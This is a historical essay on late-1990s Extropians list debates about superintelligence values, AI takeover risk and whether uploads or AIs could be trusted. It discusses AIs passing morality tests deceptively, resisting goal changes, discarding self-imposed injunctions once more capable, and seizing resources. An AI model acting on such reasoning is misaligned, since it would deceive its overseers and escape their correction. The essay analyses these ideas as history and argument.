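Bostrom first disputed the premise that nobody knows what is right. He wrote on 4 December that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could all agree on many similar statements. He added that perhaps people then alive also ought to have the chance to survive the Singularity. If waiting one year would greatly improve everyone's chances, he argued, the right thing would be to wait.

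Yudkowsky answered the same day that he was at least 90% sure that such torture was not right, and would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he saw no reason to plan for human survival. He argued that if survival really mattered morally, a superintelligence would see that and act accordingly, and that otherwise there was nothing to protect. He admitted that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying. He also thought delay gave humanity more time to destroy itself.

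On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) told Bostrom that they were "basically in agreement" about moral knowledge, so long as they spoke of probabilities and not certainties. They still disagreed about what a superintelligence would do with such knowledge. Bostrom's argument survives in a long quotation in the reply that Yudkowsky (1998) sent later that morning. Bostrom had written that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he did not see why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but that whether it acts on that knowledge depends on how moral it already is. He concluded that builders should give it strong moral drives and link them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

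Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked Bostrom to define "human". He warned that if the definition were too rigid, the machine might keep people alive and screaming for "billions and trillions and googolplexes of years", while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He said he would prefer a quick death. His reasoning was presumably that a machine that counted only biological bodies as human would classify uploading as death, and so would have a reason to prevent it forever.

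Yudkowsky thought the problem went beyond any one definition. He thought that as a machine grew more intelligent, mistakes in its original values would either cancel out, so that it reached the correct answers anyway, or build up until nobody could predict where it would end. He wanted programmers to make it seek correct answers, "not a particular set of answers". But the values might also stay roughly the same, which Bostrom was counting on. Yudkowsky's own plan was no safer from accumulating mistakes, because a program that seeks correct answers needs some test of correctness, and its programmers could get the test wrong.

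Yudkowsky allowed that he might be mistaken, and gave a 1% chance that imposed values, which he called "coercions", could lead to paradise if the alternative was extermination. Even then, he thought, people would have to give up enhancing their own intelligence or accept the same coercions in their own minds. He thought that making coercions last in human minds would reduce the chance to one in ten thousand. He gave no basis for either number.

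In his reply on 7 December, Bostrom (1998) proposed that the builders first define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and on people's gradual change into posthumans. They would then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. They would not have to foresee every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they had meant the system to apply. When asked what would happen if the builders got it wrong, he conceded, in cruder words, that everyone might be doomed.

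Bostrom thought that an eternal hell was unlikely and that safeguards could make it even less likely. For example, the builders could add a clause that let "democratic decisions by humans or human descendants" overrule the other laws. People trapped by a bad definition could then vote to overrule it. The clause would have needed much more work. Someone would still have to define a human descendant, a person who could copy himself might acquire a million votes, and a superintelligence might be able to talk the voters into anything. But Bostrom offered the clause only as an example, and it answers the complaint that a mistake in the original rules must last forever.

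Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat, so that "we can drive it safely to where we want it to go", but he did not say who "we" would be.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether it was right to protect humans. Yudkowsky wrote that ensuring a superintelligence was kind to humans, whether or not kindness was moral, would be as wrong as torturing children to death. Bostrom answered that even if it were slightly immoral, people wanted to survive, and nobody could expect them to engineer their own martyrdom. He added that even on Yudkowsky's view, protecting humans would be a wise "moral insurance policy". He argued that humans who refused to upload might waste some resources, but the universe had plenty, and that if human life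 turned out to have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

This was Bostrom's best reply, because it uses Yudkowsky's own figures. If there is a 40% chance that human awareness is good, and preserving it takes up a tiny part of the universe, then preserving it is well worth the small sacrifice. Yudkowsky could still object that nobody knew how to write the policy without creating the hell he had described. He came close to accepting the principle in February 1999, when he wrote in the thread *Posthuman mind control* that he would not let selfish, badly programmed machines less intelligent than humans wipe humanity out, since humans might have intrinsic moral value. Bostrom asked whether he would say the same about machines more intelligent than humans.

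### Three claims about intelligence and morality

The exchange mixes three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Moral truth exists, whatever anyone thinks about it.
- A superintelligence would discover it.
- A superintelligence that had discovered it would act on it.

Yudkowsky needed all of them if leaving morality to the machine was to turn out well. When Finney asked whether objective morality really existed, Yudkowsky replied, "The only honest answer is 'I don't know'", and said that it would take a superintelligence to find out. His calculation was supposed to let him proceed without knowing, but even if it succeeds, it deals only with the possibility that moral truth does not exist. If moral truth exists and the machine misses it, or finds it and is unmoved, the result could be terrible by the true standard, and that possibility does not cancel out of the calculation. Bostrom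 was worried about this, and Yudkowsky had no answer except to build the machine and see.

Fabulich doubted that a superintelligence would discover moral truth, even if such truth existed. He argued that it would have to judge every moral argument by the rules it already had. Even if it had rules for changing its rules, it would be following those too. He asked why it would not simply pursue its own interests, in the broad sense in which Mother Teresa pursued hers.

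Bostrom's position assumed much less than Yudkowsky's. His superintelligence would only have to work out what people mean by "good" and "right", a question about human beings for which there is plenty of evidence, rather than discover a morality independent of them. When Yudkowsky asked him in March 1999 whether his fundamental values were true, Bostrom replied, "I don't understand that sentence." He also didn't have to assume that moral knowledge is motivating, because the builders would supply the motive. He did have to assume two things that Yudkowsky denied: that builders could give a machine a lasting desire, and that they could choose one they would not regret.

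Yudkowsky was less confident than his plan required. On 7 December he recalled in the thread that he had once predicted that the Powers would be ethical, and had been happy until he admitted that he had "no idea what 'ethical' meant". He now wrote that he had really predicted that titanic beings would pursue a purpose he could not foresee, with no reason to spare anything in their way, and that people would approve if they were intelligent enough. He still thought that any attempt to coerce the outcome would lead to hell.

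### Would installed values last?

John Clark thought that any attempt to hardwire an AI's behaviour would only make it more likely to go insane, and that nobody could outsmart a mind vastly more intelligent than their own. Bostrom replied on 8 December, agreeing that coercion was the wrong method. He wrote that "if nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police", and argued for choosing the machines' values so that they would not want to hurt anyone.

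In August 1996, in the thread *Thinking about the future...*, Bostrom had quoted Hanson as calling legal and military deterrence "robust mechanisms for preventing violence", and wondered whether Hanson really expected a malicious AI to behave because harming humans was illegal. A few days later Hanson quoted Bostrom's own view that a single malicious machine a million times faster than a human brain could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Deterrence requires somebody strong enough to punish the offender, and a first mover by definition faces nobody that strong, so Bostrom had to rely on the machine's values.

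Billy Brown thought this was impossible as a matter of programming. He argued on 9 December that nobody knew how to build a superintelligence directly. People could only build a seed AI, several hundred thousand lines of self-modifying code that might develop into one, and any moral rules would have to develop along with the rest of the program. A fixed set of rules would eventually break, or the program would find a way around it, and rules that could change would "mutate in unpredictable ways". Brown wrote that programmers could at best teach the AI to deduce its own rules and hope that these required it to be nice.

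Brown also called Bostrom's proposal mind control, and expected an intelligent machine to notice and resent it. This objection is less convincing than the point about programming, because mind control overrides what somebody already wants, and a new AI has no earlier wishes to override. However, a machine could lose its values without resenting them, through a copying error or a badly judged revision. Brown suggested avoiding seed AI altogether and building the limited programming tool he had described to Yudkowsky, because he saw no way for humans to impose lasting constraints on such a complex self-modifying system (Brown 1998).

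Hanson suggested creating many different AIs, watching how they treated one another in contained environments, and repeatedly selecting the ones that behaved morally. People could release them once their good behaviour seemed stable. Hanson was not sure it would stay stable, because AIs in the outside world would compete again, and the competition might favour different behaviour. He again relied more on institutions than on character, and thought the only real ground for confidence was that moral behaviour might be rewarding where most other creatures were also moral.

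Just over an hour later Brown replied that if people could do this to an AI, the project had failed. Even a mildly superhuman AI would work out what the test was for and "fool us about its morality". This objection applies whatever the hardware or the details of the program, because selection works on behaviour. A good AI and an AI that wants to leave the laboratory will behave the same way if both understand the test.

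Yudkowsky objected to creating many minds. He argued that any AI people could safely contain was not the kind that threatened them, and that if they bred genuine superintelligences, at least one was sure to go mad, break out and devastate the planet. To illustrate, if each of a hundred minds independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. He said he would rather have "three million lines of Asimov Laws written in COBOL", meaning a mass of fixed rules in an old business programming language. He thought a single damaged mind had a good chance of recovering and becoming sane, which again assumes that intelligence leads to correct goals.

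Hanson answered the next day that great powers would develop from smaller ones. While only small ones existed, people could try to make them moral and hope that their descendants would inherit some of that morality. He added that people could also give lines of law code only to smaller powers, in the hope that the larger ones would not remove them. Much depended on how quickly AI would improve. If it took decades to pass from mildly to vastly superhuman, people could breed, test and correct many generations before any of them was dangerous, but a hard takeoff would leave no time to do so.

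The thread ended with a dispute about weakness of will. People often know what is right but do something else, and Brown thought this happened because they have several competing systems for deciding what to do. He proposed an AI in which many mechanisms could suggest goals but only one would choose among them. It would have a "unified will", as Brown put it on 11 December, and would never knowingly violate its own ethics. Hanson had already pointed out that many existing AI programs had conflicting goals, and on 14 December he added that few things were obvious about the design of advanced AI (Hanson, 1998). Yudkowsky replied that he would want an extremely good reason before giving an AI more than one goal system.

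A unified will would make a machine pursue its ethics consistently, which is a benefit only if those ethics are good. One careful team also could not choose the goals of every AI. A subscriber named Samael had argued that an AI would want nothing unless somebody gave it a goal. Dan Clemmensen replied that different researchers would choose different goals, and that at least one would very likely choose "enhance your intelligence".

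### Goals without a standard

Brown and Bostrom resumed the argument in February 1999. Brown described an AI that starts from the rule that harming humans is wrong, extends it to all living things, concludes that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person, and blows up McDonald's to save the cows. On 25 February Bostrom answered that builders could avoid such surprises by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as they had intended. That helps with misreadings, but not with bad intentions or cases the builders had not considered. Brown also expected the machine to improve its own goal system sooner or later, to which Bostrom replied, "Improve according to what standard?"

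That question is also a problem for Yudkowsky's position, because a machine must already prefer something to judge one goal better than another. The same evening, Yudkowsky wrote that he could build an AI with no initial goals, that superintelligences would probably have no goal systems, and that a perfectly constant set of goals was a chimera, because a mind's choices change as its knowledge grows. Bostrom replied that behaving intelligently means pursuing some purpose well. Even a military commander with no emotions has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

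Bostrom explained his idea of a fundamental value with an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which moves around on a computer screen. A list assigns a number to every possible state of the robot's small world. The robot simulates every sequence of ten moves and carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest number. A cleverer version looks further ahead and sets itself subgoals. Bostrom counted the subgoals as non-fundamental values and the values on the list as fundamental ones. Because the robot evaluates every outcome by the list, it has no other standard for evaluating the list itself.

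Yudkowsky said his own fundamental value had changed from survival to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". He expected an AI to keep that last goal for a considerable time but to drop anything more specific. Bostrom thought this sounded almost like "Do what is the best thing to do", and was therefore empty. Such a goal tells RatioBot to choose the highest number without giving it any numbers to compare.

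Bostrom filled in his own list. He wanted everyone to have the chance to be healthy and happy, to live as long as they liked and to become new kinds of beings. If he had to choose, however, he would give these things to himself and the people he loved before strangers. He was only describing his feelings, and most people would probably say the same, but the preference is awkward in someone who might write the list for everyone.

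### Bostrom's paper of 2003

On 7 December 1998 Bostrom had said that he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday about controlling a superintelligence. Five years later he published a short treatment of the subject, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which kept his old distinction between knowing what is good and wanting it. He expected a superintelligence to reason better than people about moral questions that reasoning can answer. But he thought it could have any goal. If it wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible, it would resist every attempt to change that goal while it turned the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories.

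Bostrom recommended that a superintelligence's top goal be friendliness, and argued that it would stay friendly. An agent that wants X has a reason not to turn itself into one that wants Y if it expects the change to make X less likely. For example, a friend of yours would not try to become a person who wants to hurt you. Bostrom restricted the argument to deliberate changes, and to minds with a clearly defined top goal, which many humans may not have. The argument is a good answer to Yudkowsky's prediction that a machine would reason its way out of its original values, but it does not address Brown's point about bugs.

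Bostrom now suggested that, instead of writing out a whole moral system, the builders could ask the superintelligence how they would have judged an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. They could also ask it to work out what they really meant by a request. He warned that they might otherwise get a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable now but has permanently lost something essential.

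Bostrom also warned that the builders might give the superintelligence "the more limited goal of serving only some small group", such as its creators or the people who commissioned it. This would hardly have mattered if Yudkowsky had been right in 1998 that every superintelligence would arrive at the same correct goals, whoever built it. But if a superintelligence can have any goal, its goal can be to serve only one person. Bostrom's argument for stability makes this risk worse, because a machine that starts out serving a small group has the same reason as any other to keep its goal.

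Bostrom thought that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should receive a significant share of the benefits. The benefits might be so vast that even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, so the exact division might matter less than including everyone. Selfish builders would therefore have less reason to exclude other people, because they would give up almost nothing by sharing. They could still do so, however, and Bostrom did not propose a way to prevent it.

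Bostrom had meanwhile moved closer to Yudkowsky on timing. In 1998 he had stressed taking as many precautions as time allowed. He now concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the overall risk, chiefly because a superintelligence could protect people from advanced nanotechnology.

### How Yudkowsky explained his mistake

Yudkowsky later moved towards Bostrom's position on values. He described the change in a series of posts in 2008, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The series index, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, places the events between about 2000 and 2003. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he traced his mistake, the belief that superintelligence must bring "supermorality", to his parents, who valued experience above intelligence and told him so when he argued against their religion. He came to distrust anybody who played intelligence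 down, and when people told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being good, he thought they were doing the same. He had reasoned that his own ethics depended on his intelligence, and that nobody could explain a problem of cooperation to a chimpanzee.

Understanding ethics takes intelligence, but an intelligent being is not necessarily ethical. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought of "should" as a kind of pure compulsion, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he had mistakenly equated "right" with an argument that would compel every possible mind. He had never justified this, and if no such argument exists, a superintelligence can understand everything people mean by "right" and still make paperclips.

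In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for doubting that a superintelligence would discover morality by itself, asking where it would get the method. He argued that a programmer who knows nothing about morality has no reason to think one program more likely than another to find it, or to trust a program that writes better programs. An empty mind could not even start to think about the question, because it would first need some idea of which calculation would count as thinking about it. Fabulich had raised a similar difficulty in 1998. Yudkowsky now accepted that people have to begin with the moral intuitions they already have and criticise them from within, which is close to what Bostrom had told him about torture.

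Yudkowsky's later account of himself is harsher than his posts from the time warrant. He described his younger self as sure that any superintelligence would do what was right, though he had warned readers that he did not trust his memory and did not want to reread his old writing. In December 1998 he was less sure. He knew that the machines might not be bound by morality, but went ahead because he thought the alternatives were worse. In 2008 he rejected this excuse too, and wrote that nobody should build a superintelligence on an interim understanding, however urgent the reasons.

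Yudkowsky later came to hold the position Bostrom held in 1998, though he put it in more technical language. The economist Caplan (2016), replying to him on a blog, quotes him as holding that "AIs are not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. If it is false, somebody has to give the AI that motive. In 1998 Yudkowsky had told Hughes that what mattered was for the intelligence to exist, and that after that "I've handed over the responsibility". By 2008 he thought that nobody could hand it over. He wrote that even if morality were a light from beyond humanity, a person would still use his own brain to recognise it and would still be responsible for what followed.

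## Whether any well-meaning person could be trusted to go first, March 1999

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about the values of a machine, but the first Power could also be a person who uploaded and then improved their own mind. Such a person might already care about other people, which a machine might never do. On 25 March 1999, subscribers to the Extropians list argued for just under ten hours about whether that was reason enough to let somebody go first. Yudkowsky named an obvious candidate, who replied that he would not trust himself.

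Fabulich (1999) had started the thread, *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, the day before by objecting to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's draft design for a seed AI. He argued that a goal can have value for one agent and for nobody else. An AI might want to break him down for spare parts, he might want to stay whole, and both could be correct. In that case, he had no reason to help anyone build it.

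Yudkowsky replied that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, and would die unless some kind of greater-than-human intelligence arrived soon. He asked whether anyone could be sure enough to deliberately avoid an AI-based Singularity, in the belief that AI-based Powers would kill them and human Powers would be their friends.

### Den Otter's rule

Den Otter did not expect human Powers to be his friends either. He wrote that "any kind of Power which isn't you" was an unacceptable threat, because no human could predict what it would do and everyone would be completely at its mercy. He would rather have no Singularity than live under "posthuman Gods", and he thought all libertarians and anarchists would have to agree.

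Den Otter's argument rested on his inability to predict or resist a Power, whether or not it was likely to be cruel, so no evidence of a candidate's good character could have satisfied him. This resembles the extropians' usual objection to concentrated power, except that den Otter exempted himself.

Yudkowsky argued that if everyone adopted the same rule, only one human could become a Power, so each person would sabotage all the others. He called the result a "snake-pit". He also asked why he should help den Otter build anything if den Otter alone would benefit. In a later post he predicted that if den Otter somehow became rich enough to do it alone, somebody would panic and bomb his laboratories.

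This shows that the rule is disastrous if many people follow it, but den Otter could still have been right to be afraid, since every country in an arms race may have good reason to fear the others. Even so, anyone who announces such a rule gives everyone else a reason to stop him.

### Lorrey's oath of office

Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, thought den Otter's rule was impractical. He argued that if everybody guards against even one Power arriving before them, nobody will ever upload, because someone has to be first. The early procedures would be expensive, and only a few people would have them. He concluded that it was "all a matter of trust", and that the task was to keep unethical people from uploading.

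He proposed interviewing each candidate with lie detectors and voice stress analysers to find out what they really thought about integrity and verbal contracts. Because he regarded being a god as an office, those who passed would take something like an oath of office.

When asked whom he trusted, den Otter said nobody. He suggested that a small group, bound by contract, should pool its money and brainpower and upload at the same moment, which would in theory give every member an equal chance. He admitted he had no idea what would happen after that.

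Yudkowsky did not trust people either. He wrote that he knew how human motivation worked and how it would work in Elisson, his planned AI. He would trust no mind unless he could see its source code, and he would trust Elisson over himself, even with his own interests at stake. He thought den Otter trusted his own mind only because he did not know how it was built. If some huge organisation ever learned to upload people, he expected it to pass over den Otter and choose somebody like Lee Daniel Crocker, an altruist who respected other people's goals.

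Crocker wrote of going first, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them," in a post that Lorrey quoted in his reply. Crocker said he could tolerate people whose goals he thought mildly evil, because he valued intellectual competition and hoped they might reform. He also believed that nobody could yet prove which norms were right, so people who disagreed with him kept him honest. But he said he was "more committed to rationality than to humanity", even if he became a superintelligence and worked out that the world would be better with some of humanity's atoms put to another use.

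Lorrey thought the tests were meant to do exactly this, by finding people who would keep a promise to do no harm even when nobody could punish them for breaking it. He now added that the first uploads would also have to accept hard-wired restrictions, like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, until perhaps 10,000 people had uploaded. After that, the others could limit the damage any one upload did. He expected the main obstacle to the Singularity to be integrity and trust rather than technology.

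### Reasons not to trust a good person

Den Otter told Lorrey that screening interviews would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people. He argued that anyone with enough money or intelligence could fool the equipment or bribe the investigators, that the rich and powerful had no reason to submit to screening, and that nobody could be sure of having tested everyone. He also asked who would decide what counted as ethical.

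Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in ten is dangerous, and that the tests clear every honest candidate and catch nine out of ten dangerous ones. About 1.1% of those who pass are then dangerous, or roughly 110 of Lorrey's 10,000. The other 9,890 could probably control them if defence is easy, but not if whoever strikes first wins. Lorrey's number therefore helps only if attackers have no great advantage, and many people on the list expected them to have one.

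**Cooperation may depend on needing other people.** Crocker wrote that he was an altruist "specifically because it serves my needs", since he could get what he wanted only by cooperating. If he no longer needed to cooperate, his attitude would probably change. He was unusually frank about this. The same motive would be hard to detect in someone less frank, because a person who has always needed others may not know how they would behave if they didn't.

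Max More rejected this line of thought in July 1999, when the argument resumed in the thread *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*. ("IA" stood for intelligence amplification, or enhancing human minds.) Den Otter had claimed in that thread that a superintelligence would have no rational reason to tolerate competitors. More answered that by the same reasoning adults should keep children ignorant. He would regard a richer and better educated Africa as a massive contribution to the world's output, not a threat, and he thought that even extremely powerful beings would gain from exchange. Only an omnipotent being would have nothing to gain, and he considered omnipotence a religious fantasy.

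Den Otter replied that a superintelligence could do without partners even if it were not omnipotent. It could build more computing modules when it got stuck, it would live long enough that it would not need to hurry, and it could remove its own desire for company. Other superintelligences would therefore have no value to it, or even negative value, since they would use up resources and might want to harm it. Yudkowsky, who disagreed with den Otter about almost everything else, wrote "No argument here" about the claim that a superintelligence would not need peers.

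More was right that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but this only shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them. If a Power could take the land and energy that people use and produce more with them than people would ever offer in exchange, it would gain more by robbing people than by trading with them. A Power might be able to replace a whole population cheaply with machines, which Africa's trading partners cannot do.

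Yudkowsky suggested a stranger reason for a Power to spare people. He reasoned that if killing them would frighten other intelligent races out of having their own Singularities, it might be logical to devote an octillionth of all resources to keeping humans running. He didn't know how the other races would find out, and he didn't rely on the idea.

**Enhancement may change a person's values.** Den Otter argued that even the most benevolent person might easily turn into a genocidal Power. He allowed that the reverse could happen, but asked whether Lorrey would bet his life on it. This is also a serious problem for Lorrey's safeguard, because ten thousand uploads can restrain a few who go bad, but if enhancement tends to push everyone in that direction, nobody will be left to protect ordinary humans.

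Crocker had a different worry about rationality. He said that reasoning might lead him to use people's atoms for something else, not that he would stop valuing reason. A person could thus keep all their original values and become dangerous merely by learning more. No test of character would reveal this danger, because the candidate would not know about it either.

Yudkowsky did not hold this against Crocker. He still counted Crocker as sane, because he thought neither of them would do anything irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to reach the same truth, whatever ideas they had started with. Only people who would accept that truth even if it went against them would find this reassuring. Yudkowsky was more afraid that an early upload, only slightly better than human, would run amok.

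**An upload might not keep its promises.** Lorrey wanted uploads who would keep their word on principle. Yudkowsky answered that humans had evolved integrity because they were fallible, had different goals and could hurt one another. He thought that keeping a promise for its own sake depends on emotions that would probably not govern a Power (a superintelligent being).

### Why Yudkowsky's injunctions would dissolve

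Yudkowsky thought promises had some use. In the same post he quoted an unpublished part of *Coding a Transhuman AI* about what he called absolute injunctions, rules that a mind follows even when it seems to have a good reason to break them. He observed that people often do terrible things because they misunderstand their situation. Honour and the belief that the end does not justify the means protect them from some of these mistakes.

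He planned to give his AI similar precautions, stated as pieces of knowledge. One was to let a human check any change to its goals, because after even a small error the AI might not want to change them back. The most important was to keep all the precautions for as long as it could, and not to imagine conditions that would release it from them. Only a Power should be able to drop them.

An injunction of this kind stops a mind that has wrongly concluded that something awful is a good idea. It also gives other people something to rely on, because they will not trust a promise that has exceptions. Yudkowsky said he had such an injunction himself. He could imagine destroying humanity, himself included, to save many other intelligent races, but "under no conditions would I use us for spare atoms".

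His reasoning compares two risks. Let a "trigger" be a belief that would permit the forbidden act, such as the belief that human lives are useless. A person should have no such trigger if

chance of acting on it wrongly × harm done > chance of acting on it rightly × good done

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm and the good are equally large, and that a person has a one in a thousand chance of being wrongly convinced and a one in a million chance of being rightly convinced. The trigger would then do a thousand times more harm than good on average, so it is better never to have it, even though that means missing the rare case in which it would be right. Bryan Moss, a self-described "ultra egoist", remarked the next day that someone like him might mistake a whim to destroy humanity for justifiable suicide.

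A superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes. If its chance of being wrongly convinced fell to one in a billion, the same calculation would favour the trigger by a thousand to one. Yudkowsky concluded that the injunction would no longer hold, because its justification would be plainly false. A person would have to be irrational to keep following it, and an AI would need the kind of coercion he opposed.

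He predicted that a superintelligent version of himself would decide differently, but he was careful not to adopt the exception "I may do this if I am superintelligent", because a person with paranoid schizophrenia might believe that he already was. This is sensible protection against an unstable human or an early upload with delusions of grandeur, but not against the Power that eventually emerges. His explanation also weakens the second use of an injunction, since anyone who reads it knows that the promise will expire just when they need it most.

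Whether a promise must lose its force as a person's judgement improves depends on why they keep it. Yudkowsky treated honesty and mercy as means to doing what is right, so a mind that could see directly what was right would no longer need them. But a person who values keeping their word for its own sake still has a reason to keep it when their judgement improves. They would also have a reason to avoid any enhancement that might weaken that value. Bostrom later made the same argument about machines. Lorrey was looking for people like this, but he would have had to distinguish them from people who sincerely believed they held this value and had never had the power to find out.

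### Whether source code is better than character

The same reasons apply in part to Yudkowsky's machine, so he needed a separate argument for preferring it. In July he wrote that human minds were too messy to survive changes to their own architecture and faced a much higher risk of "destructive insanity" than a cleanly designed AI. Den Otter replied that an AI would begin as a human creation, no doubt a flawed one, and that he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers.

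Den Otter also proposed a way to make enhancement safer. An upload could run slow copies of himself, test new settings on them, and then end or absorb the copies before modifying his own mind. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would object. They might, and a copy that knew it was being tested might also hide how it had changed, much as Brown had predicted an AI would.

Yudkowsky was right that a designer can inspect a program in a way that nobody can inspect a brain, and that evolution did not prepare brains for upgrades. But in 1999 Elisson was only a plan, so Yudkowsky knew only how its motives were supposed to work. A seed AI would also rewrite itself, and its later code might be far beyond his understanding. Everyone else would have to trust his account of the code before they could trust the machine.

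### The selfish case for building an AI

Yudkowsky thought that even someone as self-interested as den Otter should want an AI. In his morning post of 25 March, he argued that if AI-based Powers were hostile, human-based ones almost certainly would be too, and only the first human to become a Power would survive as one. He put a randomly chosen person's chance of being that human at one in six billion, and said that even the best-placed person's chance could not exceed one in a hundred.

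He also expected AI to arrive long before uploading, and thought that delaying AI would make a devastating war more likely. He concluded that a selfish person's best chance was to create an AI as quickly as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

To write the comparison out, let *A* be the chance of surviving until somebody can build a superhuman AI and *U* the chance of surviving until somebody can become a Power by uploading. Let *b* be the chance that the AI is benevolent and *f* the chance of being the first human Power. The AI is the better bet if

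*A* × *b* > *U* × *f*

That evening Yudkowsky called the benevolence of the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip", and he repeated that figure in July. If uploading comes later, *U* cannot be larger than *A*. The AI is therefore at least fifty times better if *f* is one in a hundred, and at least three billion times better if *f* is one in six billion. In July he also tried figures less favourable to his argument, a 10% chance of a benevolent AI against a 1% chance of being among the first six uploads, and the AI was still ten times better.

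Yudkowsky put the chance that superintelligences, or Powers, would be benevolent at 50% because he did not know; he could find no account of their motives that fitted the evidence. If they were hungry, he asked, why had older civilisations not already eaten the Earth, and if they wanted to help others to a Singularity, why had they sent no robots? Den Otter suggested that humans might be the first intelligent species, and thought the chance of benevolence should be much lower than 50% if superintelligences acted on reason. On 1 August, Yudkowsky admitted that his estimate was 10% on some days and 70% on others.

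A larger problem with the calculation is that it counts unlike things. The figure of one in a hundred applies only if Powers are hostile, because only then must a person be first in order to survive. If Powers are benevolent, it doesn't matter who uploads first, just as it doesn't matter who builds the AI. Yudkowsky himself said that human and machine Powers would almost certainly be alike in this respect. The fairer comparison is therefore

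*A* × *b* > *U* × (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With *b* at 50% and *f* at 1%, this becomes 0.5 × *A* > 0.505 × *U*. The fifty-fold advantage disappears, and if *A* and *U* were equal, uploading would be slightly better. AI is the better choice only because people are more likely to live to see it. Yudkowsky came close to saying this on 1 August, when he wrote that he expected nanotechnological war first, then AI, then uploading, and that he would have been "a big uploading fan" if the last two had been reversed.

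The comparison also leaves out the possibility that nobody becomes a Power, which den Otter would have preferred to a Power he did not control. Yudkowsky put the chance of such a world close to zero. Sandberg doubted that there would be a single winner. In a comment that another subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, quoted on 29 March, he wrote that if somebody has a technology, many others probably have it or nearly have it. If Sandberg was right, no one person would have to be trustworthy enough to rule the rest. Burkhead himself told both sides that they were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists.

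### How the group plan changes the odds

By July den Otter no longer insisted on being first, only on being among the first. His group could have 600 members or 6,000, provided they all uploaded together. He estimated that everyone's chance of survival would then probably be better than 10%, and might reach 50% for the members. He expected the altruists among them to protect ordinary humans, and the others to compromise rather than risk a lethal conflict. If everybody's personality changed beyond recognition, he thought, humanity would be no worse off than under an AI.

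The group plan mainly raises *f*, which the table below sets at 50% for a member of the group and 1% for somebody acting alone. The table sets *A* at 30%, close to Yudkowsky's remark on 1 August that his chances of beating nanotechnology were falling into the thirties. The 10% for *U*, both survival figures in the last row, and the 5% chance of benevolence, which represents den Otter's doubts about AI, are illustrative. All the rows assume, generously to den Otter, that somebody can hold AI back until uploading works.

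| Assumptions | Chance of a good outcome from AI | Chance of a good outcome from uploading |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 50%, acting alone | 15% | 5.1% |
| *b* = 50%, in the group | 15% | 7.5% |
| *b* = 5%, acting alone | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| *b* = 5%, in the group | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| *b* = 50%, in the group, with *A* = 80% and *U* = 70% | 40% | 52.5% |

With the survival chances in the first four rows, the group plan is better than AI whenever *b* is below 20%. Yudkowsky's own estimate fell below that on his pessimistic days, so his conclusion did depend on how likely the machine was to be benevolent. The last row represents den Otter's view that war was less dangerous than Yudkowsky thought. Den Otter argued that most people would survive even a full-scale nuclear war, and that defenders could fight runaway nanomachines, whereas a hostile AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that a single person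 in a laboratory might one day build a complete nanotechnological arsenal within hours, with no balance of power to restrain him.

Den Otter also proposed raising *U* by waiting on Mars. Brown (1999), in *Space Colony Survival*, objected that a colony could reach its own Singularity only with a huge scientific staff. He thought it would need tens of thousands of people if all of them were outstanding, and more likely several hundred thousand of more ordinary ability. He calculated that even if launch costs fell sharply, the colony would have only a hundredth of the people and a ten-thousandth of the equipment it needed. Den Otter thought a couple of hundred specialists with early nanotechnology and several decades of supplies could manage, because they would need only to survive and upload. Brown's objection is stronger, because the colonists would have to leave after nanotechnology had become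 advanced enough to keep the colony alive but before it had destroyed the Earth.

The group also had to delay AI. Yudkowsky had estimated that the first uploads would come twenty years after AI, and that ordinary people would be able to afford the procedure twenty years after that. Den Otter replied that only the first twenty years mattered, because the Singularity would immediately follow the first wave of uploads. He thought delaying AI that long would be very hard but feasible, and joked that stopping Yudkowsky would be easy. Yudkowsky answered that shooting him would gain den Otter only a few years. It would also end his work on enhancing human intelligence, which den Otter wanted, and slowing AI down would increase the risk of destruction for everybody.

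The plan also failed to remove the problem of trust. Den Otter wanted security systems to prevent any member from "ascending on the sly", but members would have to trust whoever ran them. When he claimed that a group of almost any size could in theory upload together, Yudkowsky asked whether he meant six million people, and said there was zero chance of keeping that many equally intelligent as they improved. Den Otter doubted that so many would want to join. He suggested that machines without consciousness might keep the members equal for a while, but conceded that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". A member who gained a small lead could use it to improve faster, and the group would then have its own first mover. Den Otter had also proposed testing the procedure on volunteers, preferably people who did not understand what uploading could do for them, which might have given prospective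 members reason to doubt that he would treat them fairly.

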